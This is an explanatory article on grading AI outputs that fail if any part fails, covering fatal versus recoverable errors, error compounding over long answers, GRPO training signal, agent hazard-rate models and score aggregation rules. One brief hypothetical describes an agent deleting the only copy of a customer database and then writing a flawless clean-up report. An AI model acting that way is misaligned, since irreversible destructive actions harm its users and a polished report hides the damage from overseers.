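# Grading outputs where a single error invalidates the whole answer

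## Answers that fail if any part fails

When a language model writes a proof, a program or a plan, a *grader* judges how good it is. The grader may be a person, a test suite, a proof checker or another model, and developers use its score to measure the model and to train it. Scoring is fairly forgiving when an answer's merits are separate. It gets harder when every necessary part has to be right, because one error can then make a long, mostly correct answer useless to the person who asked for it.

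A proof fails if any step in it is false. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own mathematical research whose answers they had not yet made public. One asks whether a probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the two agree on which events have probability zero. They are not equivalent. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) put the question to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash three times and got the wrong answer each time. In one run, the model asserted without proof that the original measure is equivalent to a much simpler Gaussian one, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim is false in three dimensions, though every later step follows correctly from it.

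Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to be searched. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in a version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested. The faulty line computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so if low is 1,050,000,000 and high is 1,150,000,000, the sum wraps round to −2,094,967,296 and the midpoint becomes −1,047,483,648, which is not a position in any list. The program works on lists of fewer than about a billion items. The bug lay dormant for roughly two decades, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of Bloch's post, *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2025).

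The third case is an invented travel plan. The flight, the hotel and the museum tickets are each fine on their own, but the hotel is on an island. The day's only ferry there leaves at 14:00, and the flight lands at 14:10.

A *conjunctive answer* is correct only if all of its necessary parts are correct, just as the logical conjunction "A and B and C" is true only if A, B and C are each true. A proof is one example. If a proof has nineteen sound steps and one false lemma, the sound steps establish at best that the theorem holds if the lemma does. Since the lemma is false, they give no reason to believe the theorem. In an essay, by contrast, a reader can skip one weak paragraph in ten and still have nine good ones.

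The definition includes the word "necessary" because an answer can contain false parts that nothing else depends on. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system of language model agents that check the proofs in statistics papers using Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each inference. One of its test papers has a lemma with a faulty proof. A theorem in the paper uses the lemma for one of its clauses, so the theorem holds only conditionally, with only that clause in doubt. A corollary cites the same lemma but doesn't need it, so the fault doesn't affect the corollary, even though a check based only on citations would have marked it as damaged too.

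Whether a single error invalidates an answer also depends on how the answer will be used. A failed proof may still give a mathematician useful ideas, but it is useless to one who needs the theorem. Similarly, if an essay gives the wrong dosage for a drug, that error invalidates the essay for a reader who intends to take the drug.

### Telling fatal errors from recoverable ones

Most long answers contain some error, and a grader that failed every answer with a misplaced comma would be useless, so the grader's first task is to sort errors. A *fatal error* makes the whole answer fail its purpose. A *recoverable error* is a local slip that someone can fix without changing the rest of the answer. Some errors fit both descriptions. Bloch's bug breaks the search on a very long list, but someone can fix it by changing one line to low + (high − low) / 2. The grader can settle most cases, including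 this one, by asking three questions in order.

1. Does the answer still serve its purpose with the error left in? If it does, the error is not fatal.
2. If it doesn't, can someone fix the error locally and leave everything else as it stands? If nobody can, the error is fatal.
3. If somebody can, would the user notice the error before relying on the answer? A fix helps only if someone makes it. When the user would run, publish or board the thing as it is, the grader should treat the error as fatal.

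| Error | Still serves its purpose? | Local fix? | Noticed in time? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typo in the wording of a proof | Yes | Yes | Usually | Recoverable |
| Omitted routine step | Yes, for an expert | Yes | Usually | Recoverable |
| False lemma that the proof needs | No | Rarely | Often not | Fatal |
| Irreversible wrong action | No | No | Too late | Fatal |

The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had written. A day later it withdrew three of them over a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the two others depended. OpenAI kept another fourteen manuscripts and revised them. The changes that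 Retraction Watch lists range from proof repairs and corrected statements to one obsolete citation, and some of the repairs probably changed far more text than correcting a sign would.

When a proof omits steps, it is hard to decide which ones are routine. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had expert referees grade AI-written proofs and gave them a rule for doubtful cases. The referee asks whether a mathematician who knows the field could fix the gap reliably enough that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the proof needs only minor revisions; otherwise, it needs major ones. This is a stricter version of the second question above, because a gap that an expert could *probably* fill does not pass.

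The strictness seems right, given how models tend to leave things out. Those referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Banerjee and Bhattacharjee read eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that each contained at least one unsupported claim that the argument depended on. They also built a detector that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and has a second model judge each hit. It caught the problem in four of the proofs. In the other four, Gemini had used no such phrase and had applied a theorem or formula in a setting where it does not hold. Eight proofs from one mid-range model are too few for the proportions to mean much, but the misses show why a grader can't identify a harmless omission by its wording.

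A true lemma with a false step in its proof is treated differently from a false lemma, which the third row of the table covers. In *KAPPA*'s test paper, the lemma with the faulty proof correctly states that ρ = θ²σ²/(θ² + σ²) is no larger than the smaller of θ² and σ². But the proof relies on the claim that ρ is at most *half* the smaller one, which fails at θ² = 1 and σ² = 3, where ρ is 3/4. The system recorded a gap in the argument rather than an error in the result. A correct proof takes one line: ρ is θ² multiplied by σ²/(θ² + σ²), a fraction no larger than 1, and the same argument works for σ². After the proof was rewritten, the lemma passed and the condition on the theorem was removed.

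A true conclusion does not always make an error recoverable, though. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had expert annotators sort errors into the same two classes. One example is a model's proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. In step 5, the model defines a normal vector pointing to the right of the curve but then uses the formula for one pointing to the left, which the annotators marked as recoverable. In step 9, it finds that the circle is the only curve satisfying a condition that every shortest curve must satisfy, and concludes that the circle is the shortest without proving that a shortest curve exists. The annotators marked this error as fatal. Although the theorem is true, the proof does not establish it, and the missing existence argument is a substantial piece of mathematics.

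When a model takes actions as well as writing text, some of its errors can't be undone. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that operates software on someone's behalf, deletes the only copy of a customer database and then writes a flawless report on the clean-up. Editing the report does not bring the data back. People can catch an error in a written plan before they act on it. For example, a traveller who reads the ferry timetable the night before can still change a conflicting flight.

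The third question is the hardest to answer honestly, because users and reviewers overlook a lot. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory manuscript that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra reviewed for twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a checking agent in which one model proposes errors and another validates them, then found one. Liu helped build OSVerify and picked the case to illustrate its strengths, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It is still a reason not to assume that somebody will catch a mistake later.

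### What a grader reports

*Outcome supervision* trains a model on one verdict for the finished answer, and *process supervision* trains it on a verdict for each step. For the circle proof, outcome supervision would mark the whole answer wrong, whereas process supervision would mark step 9 as the error. Where no test suite or proof checker exists, developers often train a *reward model* to score answers, then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's answers.

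Graders can reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If a grader reads 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs, accepts 45 of the correct ones and rejects 30 of the incorrect ones, the rates are 90% and 60%. Both rates are needed to judge a grader, since one that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero. When a single error invalidates an answer, the true negative rate tends to be the lower of the two, because to reject a bad proof for the right reason, the grader has to find the one step that breaks it.

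### How a score trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each a number called the *reward*, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. That leaves open what "higher" means. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. Earlier methods trained a separate model to estimate how well an answer ought to do, and as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, GRPO replaces that model with the group's average. The result of the comparison is the answer's *advantage*. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, *F-GRPO* (2026) gives it as

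$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of their spread. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a model writes four proofs and the grader gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failed proof gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Some software computes the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) The advantages always add up to zero.

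| Scores | Advantages |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The last two rows matter most for strict grading. If all four proofs fail, the average is 0 and every proof scores exactly the average. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations either set the result to zero or rely on the small constant in the denominator, which also makes it zero, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, which leaves only an optional penalty, added by some developers, for drifting away from a reference model. The model therefore learns nothing about proofs from a group of four failures or a group of four successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026)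 stresses that learning depends on the spread of the scores and not on their level, however many of the answers were wrong.

How often do all the scores in a group agree? If the model gets a question right with probability p, independently each time, and the group has G answers, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the chance as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In group-relative training, a question provides no training signal when all its sampled answers get the same score. With four answers that each pass with probability p, the chance of this is 12.5% at p = 0.5, 81% at p = 0.05, and 96% at p = 0.01. Sampling sixteen answers, four times as many, reduces the last two figures only to 44% and 85%. Easy questions have the same problem, since the chance at p = 0.95 is the same as at p = 0.05. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives that the signal from pass/fail rewards is strongest at a success rate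 of one half. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this more favorably as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on questions at the edge of the model's ability. This helps when the question set contains many such questions, but there may be few when answers are long and every part must be correct, because one fatal error anywhere reduces the score to 0.

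*Partial credit*, a score above zero for an answer that is not fully correct, can give training a signal when every answer fails, but it also reinforces wrong answers. Suppose four proofs all contain a fatal error, and the grader gives them 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 for the parts that look right. The standard deviation is about 0.177, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then reinforces the best-looking failed proof with an advantage of 1.41, not far short of the 1.73 that went to a correct one.

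## How small error rates add up over a long answer

Suppose an answer has n necessary steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of how the others went. It gets the first two right with probability p × p and the first three with probability p × p × p, so the chance that the whole answer is correct is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n$$

If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that every step is correct is 90.4% for 10 steps, 36.6% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. A model with well-calibrated 99% confidence in each of 100 steps should therefore have only 37% confidence in the whole answer.

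To find how long an answer can get before success drops to some level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

$$n = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is 68.97, so success falls below half at 69 steps. When the error rate is small, −ln(p) is almost the same as 1 − p, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps. At 99.5% per step, success falls below half at 139 steps. For a 100-step answer to be right 99% of the time, the error rate per step has to be about 1 in 10,000.

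*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and draws an optimistic conclusion from it. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that the model can finish, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

### Are the steps independent and equally important?

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the formula to argue that current language models are "doomed". These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. If every token has some fixed chance of ruining the answer beyond recovery, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. Whether errors are independent and unrecoverable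 is an empirical question.

Tokens are also not equally important. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. They propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the model never makes a fatal error on the others, the answer is right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate. Accuracy would still decay exponentially if the number of key tokens grew in proportion to the answer's length. Arbuzov and colleagues conjecture that it grows more slowly, but they present their model as a synthesis of other people's results and haven't fitted it to data. The conjecture seems doubtful for proofs to the extent that longer proofs have more lemmas that can be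 false.

Without independence, the exact formula is still a product:

$$P(\text{all correct}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times\cdots$$

Here P(3 | 1, 2) is the chance of getting step 3 right given that steps 1 and 2 are right. Dependence between steps can raise this product as well as lower it. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.2% on half of the questions and 1.8% on the other half. The average is still 1%, but the model gets 49% of its 100-step answers right, compared with 36.6% if the rate were 1% on every question, because the errors are concentrated in fewer answers.

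Sinha and colleagues tested how step accuracy changes over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, so its accuracy must have dropped after the nearly perfect start.

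To find out why accuracy drops over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier outputs with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even after an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, which suggests that the length of the context itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still did worse after one with errors. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show self-conditioning.

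Self-conditioning matters less for strict grading than one might expect, because it sets in only after an error, and if that error was fatal, the answer had already failed. The all-or-nothing score falls because accuracy declines even when all earlier turns were correct. An evaluator who measures accuracy at every turn and multiplies the results would therefore underestimate how often a self-conditioning model gets everything right. Self-conditioning does lower partial credit, and it could also lower the strict score if early recoverable slips make later fatal errors more likely.

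Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, these limits correspond to one error in about every 9,800, 1,900 and 540 additions, respectively. Those models are now more than a year old, and adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most useful work.

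### Failure rates on longer tasks

Real tasks rarely come with a step count, so some researchers use the time a person would need. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates for each model the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant *hazard rate* explained METR's data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of work, given no failure so far. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance:

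$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where t is the task's length in human time and h is the model's half-life. Doubling the length squares the success rate, just as doubling n squares pⁿ. The model should reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% on tasks about one-seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a half-life of 59 minutes, the predicted length for 80% success is 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

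In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter and lets the hazard change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. These findings persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The two curves below have the same half-success length.

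| Task length, as a multiple of the half-success length | Success, constant hazard | Success, κ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |

So a falling hazard makes success more likely on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach on short ones. If the half-success length is one hour, a constant hazard gives 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds, while a Weibull with κ = 0.6 gives it on tasks of about 3 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and allows a 99% length some twenty times longer, as Ord notes. The data don't show which curve is right at 99% success, a level of reliability that strict grading often needs.

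These curves don't necessarily describe what happens *within* a task. Suppose the hazard is constant in every task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes. Overall success is 73% on 10-minute tasks and 58% on 20-minute ones, whereas a single constant hazard that matched the first figure would predict 53% for the second. The overall hazard seems to fall because the hard tasks tend to fail first, leaving mostly easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that, under a standard model of varying difficulty, the fitted κ is only a lower bound on the shape within each task. If the fitted κ is 0.6, the hazard within a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising.

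Repeated runs of the same tasks can narrow this down. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard and some evidence of a rising one in the strongest models. But this interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step problems were the first halves of the 48-step ones, and Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. Gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when another 48 followed.

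The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the effect for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. The result comes from two fairly small models on one artificial task, but it is a good reason not to measure p on short problems and raise it to the power of a longer problem's length.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that success on real tasks falls faster than geometric decay (pⁿ) predicts, but its average success rates fall more slowly. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in four length classes. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. They treat the long tasks as about four times as long as the short ones, so geometric decay would predict 0.763⁴, or 33.9%, on long tasks, well below the observed 50.5%.

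Raising the average to the fourth power is slightly unfair because the models differ so much. Predicting each model's score separately and then averaging gives 45.6%, which is still too low, and eight of the ten models scored above their own predictions. On medium tasks, which are twice as long as the short ones, the models split more evenly around their predictions, which average 62.1%, with six falling short. Khanal and colleagues' evidence for faster decay comes mainly from two weak models. Qwen3 30B scored 22.2% on long tasks against a prediction of 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo scored 12.1% on medium tasks against 28.6%. On long tasks, Mistral Nemo again scored 12.1%, above its prediction of 8.2%.

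They argue that an agent which has made a mistake tends to persist in it. That can't produce faster-than-geometric decay, because the geometric formula already assumes that no agent ever recovers. Where decay is fast, another of their findings is a better explanation. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. The long tasks seem to have been harder from the start, as in Zhao's experiment. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also report that faults typically occur early in failed runs.

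*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It cites a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. An average success rate doesn't show this difference between runs.

### Adding recovery

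All the formulas so far treat the first fatal error as final. That is right for a deleted database but not for a draft that the model can still revise. Suppose that at each step a correct answer goes wrong with probability e, and the model repairs a wrong one with probability r. If xₙ is the chance that the answer is correct after n steps, then

$$x_{n+1} = (1-e)\,x_n + r\,(1-x_n)$$

because an answer is correct at the next step either if it was correct and stayed so, or if it was wrong and got repaired. Starting from x₀ = 1, the solution is

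$$x_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

When r = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula, (1 − e)ⁿ. When r is above zero, the success rate levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling toward zero.

| Steps, with e = 1% | No repair | r = 1% | r = 9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

The assumption that one repair fixes every accumulated error is generous. But the model shows why LeCun's conclusion depends so heavily on errors being unrecoverable, since even a small chance of repair completely changes the long-run result.

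It also helps to catch errors before they enter the answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the task into one model call per move and gave each call the strategy and the current position. They then sampled answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

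$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

"Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" tests models on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves, where one wrong move spoils the run. The error rate in responses of normal length was roughly 1 in 1,000 per move. At that rate, the chance of a perfect run is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. The paper reduces errors by sampling repeated answers for each move until one answer leads by a set number of votes. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. With a lead of three, GPT-4.1 mini made all the moves without an error.

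The calculation requires errors on the same move to be nearly independent, since voting doesn't help if every sample makes the same mistake. In practice, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds. Discarding overlong or badly formatted responses reduced the problem. The task was also unusually convenient. Unlike a mathematician looking for a proof, Meyerson and colleagues knew the strategy and the right size for a step, and could compare votes by exact match.

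Checking each step and retrying when the check fails is a more general method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyze a system that makes up to R attempts at each of N steps and keeps the first one that passes. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that an *accepted* step is wrong. The chance that every step is accepted and correct is at least

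$$\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N$$

For 100 steps, with ρ = 0.5, R = 12 and α = 0.0002, this is 95.6%, and the system needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. More attempts make the system less likely to get stuck, but they don't catch wrong steps that pass the check. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong and nothing later repairs them, the checker's mistakes compound just as the model's did, and success can't exceed 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is again 36.6%. To guarantee 95% over 100 steps, the check must accept fewer than about one wrong step in every 1,950 accepted steps.

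### What a pass rate says about the steps

Evaluators often have only the final pass rate and want to estimate per-step accuracy from it. If a model passes half of a set of 20-step problems, taking the 20th root of the pass rate gives 0.5^(1/20), or 96.6% per step. This is the geometric mean of the chances of getting each step right when all earlier steps are right. It is a different measure from the share of correct steps in the answers, which also counts steps after the first error.

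Models that fail in different ways can have the same 50% pass rate on 20-step problems. One may have a 3.4% error rate on every step. Another may be perfect on 19 steps and have a 50% chance of getting the hardest one right. A third may always solve half of the problems and never the rest. On 40-step problems built the same way, the first model would pass 25%, while the third might still pass 50%. So an evaluator can't tell from the pass rate alone which step to work on or how the model will do on problems of another length.

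Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 50 passes in 100 independent problems, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The implied accuracy per step varies only from 95.5% to 97.5%, but the predicted pass rate for 100-step problems varies from 1% to 8%, even if every assumption of the formula holds.

A pass rate of zero is the least informative result. If a model fails all of 100 problems, its true pass rate is probably below 3%. If each problem has 100 steps, the model's accuracy per step could still be anything up to about 96.6%. The evaluator can only find out how close the model is to passing by checking the individual steps.

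### Why steady progress can look sudden

The same arithmetic can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before, and the test has 20-step problems.

| Error rate per step | Whole answers correct |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |

On a chart of whole-answer scores, models seem to make no progress for two generations, and then the ability appears. Around 2022, researchers described many such jumps as *emergent abilities*, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often produced the jump. According to Quanta Magazine, larger models got more and more of the digits right on addition problems, even where a score that required every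 digit to match rose suddenly.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested nineteen models on multi-step problems. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored close to zero, while those trained with more scored much higher. The paper offers the plausible hypothesis that this jump comes from errors accumulating over the steps, since the last step of one problem type was simple division, which hardly needs a new ability.

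The metric explains some reported jumps but not all, as a 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used to count a jump as emergent would exclude four increasingly large models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear once a model's training loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls below a certain level, whether or not the metric is continuous. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models fell into two clusters even when the score was the loss on the worst single token, which changes continuously.

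When every step of an answer must be right, the jump in usefulness is real whatever causes it. Someone who needs a correct 20-step answer gets almost nothing from a model with a 40% error rate per step and quite a lot from one with 5%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that, for general capabilities, people often care about the score that jumps, and it isn't clear that anyone can predict it from the one that improves smoothly. Researchers may also find the right smooth score only after the jump, when they know what to look for. Drawing many more samples can show progress earlier without giving partial credit. The model with a 40% error rate gets about one 20-step answer in 27,000 right, so a test of 100 problems would almost certainly record no correct answers.

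## Turning many checks into one score

A grader that checks each step of a ten-step proof produces ten verdicts, but a benchmark or a training run needs a single number. The *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns the verdicts into that number. It determines how much a fatal error lowers the score, even when every verdict is correct.

Let $v_i$ be 1 if the answer meets requirement $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that requirement. The *weighted sum*, divided by the total weight so that it runs from 0 to 1, is

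$$\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, a weighted average is the fraction of requirements met. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes sums and averages as the default for *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also uses a weighted sum as its general formula for a rubric's reward. The *pass-rate reward* for programs is likewise the fraction of tests passed.

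*All-or-nothing* scoring multiplies the verdicts, so the result is 1 only if every verdict is 1:

$$\prod_i v_i$$

Some graders give each step a probability $s_i$ of being correct instead of a yes or no. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) scores a solution by the *product* of these probabilities, and *VersaPRM* (2025) includes the *minimum* among its rules:

$$\prod_i s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_i s_i$$

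The last rule puts a weighted sum behind a *gate*, a condition that must hold before any other credit counts. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for agents, uses

$$G\times\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where G is 1 if the answer meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise.

Suppose step 4 of the ten-step proof is a false lemma that the theorem needs, and the other nine steps are sound. The grader gives each sound step a probability of 0.98. It gives the lemma 0.05 if it catches the error, or 0.90 and a verdict of "correct" if it doesn't.

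| Rule | Error caught | Error missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.90 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Sum behind a gate on the lemma | 0 | 1 |

The equal-weight sum gives the worthless proof a high score even when the grader catches the error. The other rules do so only when the grader misses the error, which no aggregation rule can correct for.

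### How a sum lets good parts make up for a fatal one

Under a weighted sum, an answer that fails one requirement can make up the lost points on others. Decision analysts call such rules *compensatory*. *PEJWAK* (2026), a decision analysis paper, contrasts the weighted sum with a weighted product, in which a single zero makes the whole score zero.

Compensation can put answers in the wrong order. The proof with the false lemma scores 0.9, while a proof with a sound lemma but two missing routine justifications, both recoverable errors, scores 0.8. A sum can also give the same score to very different answers, which *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls reward ambiguity. For example, two answers may each meet half of the requirements without meeting any of the same ones.

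A developer could give the lemma more weight. Its weight has to exceed the combined weight of all the other steps to guarantee that a proof with a false lemma never outranks one with a true lemma. With a weight of 10 for the lemma and 1 for each of the other nine steps, a proof with only the lemma wrong scores 9/19, or 0.47. If the proof had two essential lemmas with a weight of 10 each, it would still score 18/28, or 0.64, with one of them false. An answer with more essential parts therefore keeps more credit after failing one, and if all ten steps are equally essential, the score is back at 0.9.

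A criterion's nominal weight may also differ from its real influence on the score. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight times this gain. Suppose a judge scores formatting, which is easy to check, 0.95 when it is correct and 0.05 when it isn't, but scores a lemma, which is harder to check, 0.6 when it is valid and 0.4 when it isn't. The gains are 0.9 and 0.2, so with equal weights, formatting counts 4.5 times as much as the lemma.

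Rescaling the scores to equalize the gains made the rankings worse in an experiment by Fan and colleagues. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, even though they used the true labels for the rescaling. This is partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. Rounding each score to yes or no, without rescaling, reduced the share to 31.4%, probably because it creates many ties. The experiment doesn't test whether a score penalizes fatal errors enough, because its "correct" ranking is a count of the criteria met.

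A gate stops high scores on other criteria from making up for a failure on an essential one, and still separates better answers from worse ones among those that pass. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models on questions about images and divide the criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer gets zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. An answer can pass with one partly met essential criterion, which makes sense if the shortfall is a recoverable error. Bank-World's code for single-turn tasks subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory requirement and then raises negative scores to zero. This is equivalent to a gate because the weighted sum can't exceed 1.

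### Should a longer answer score lower?

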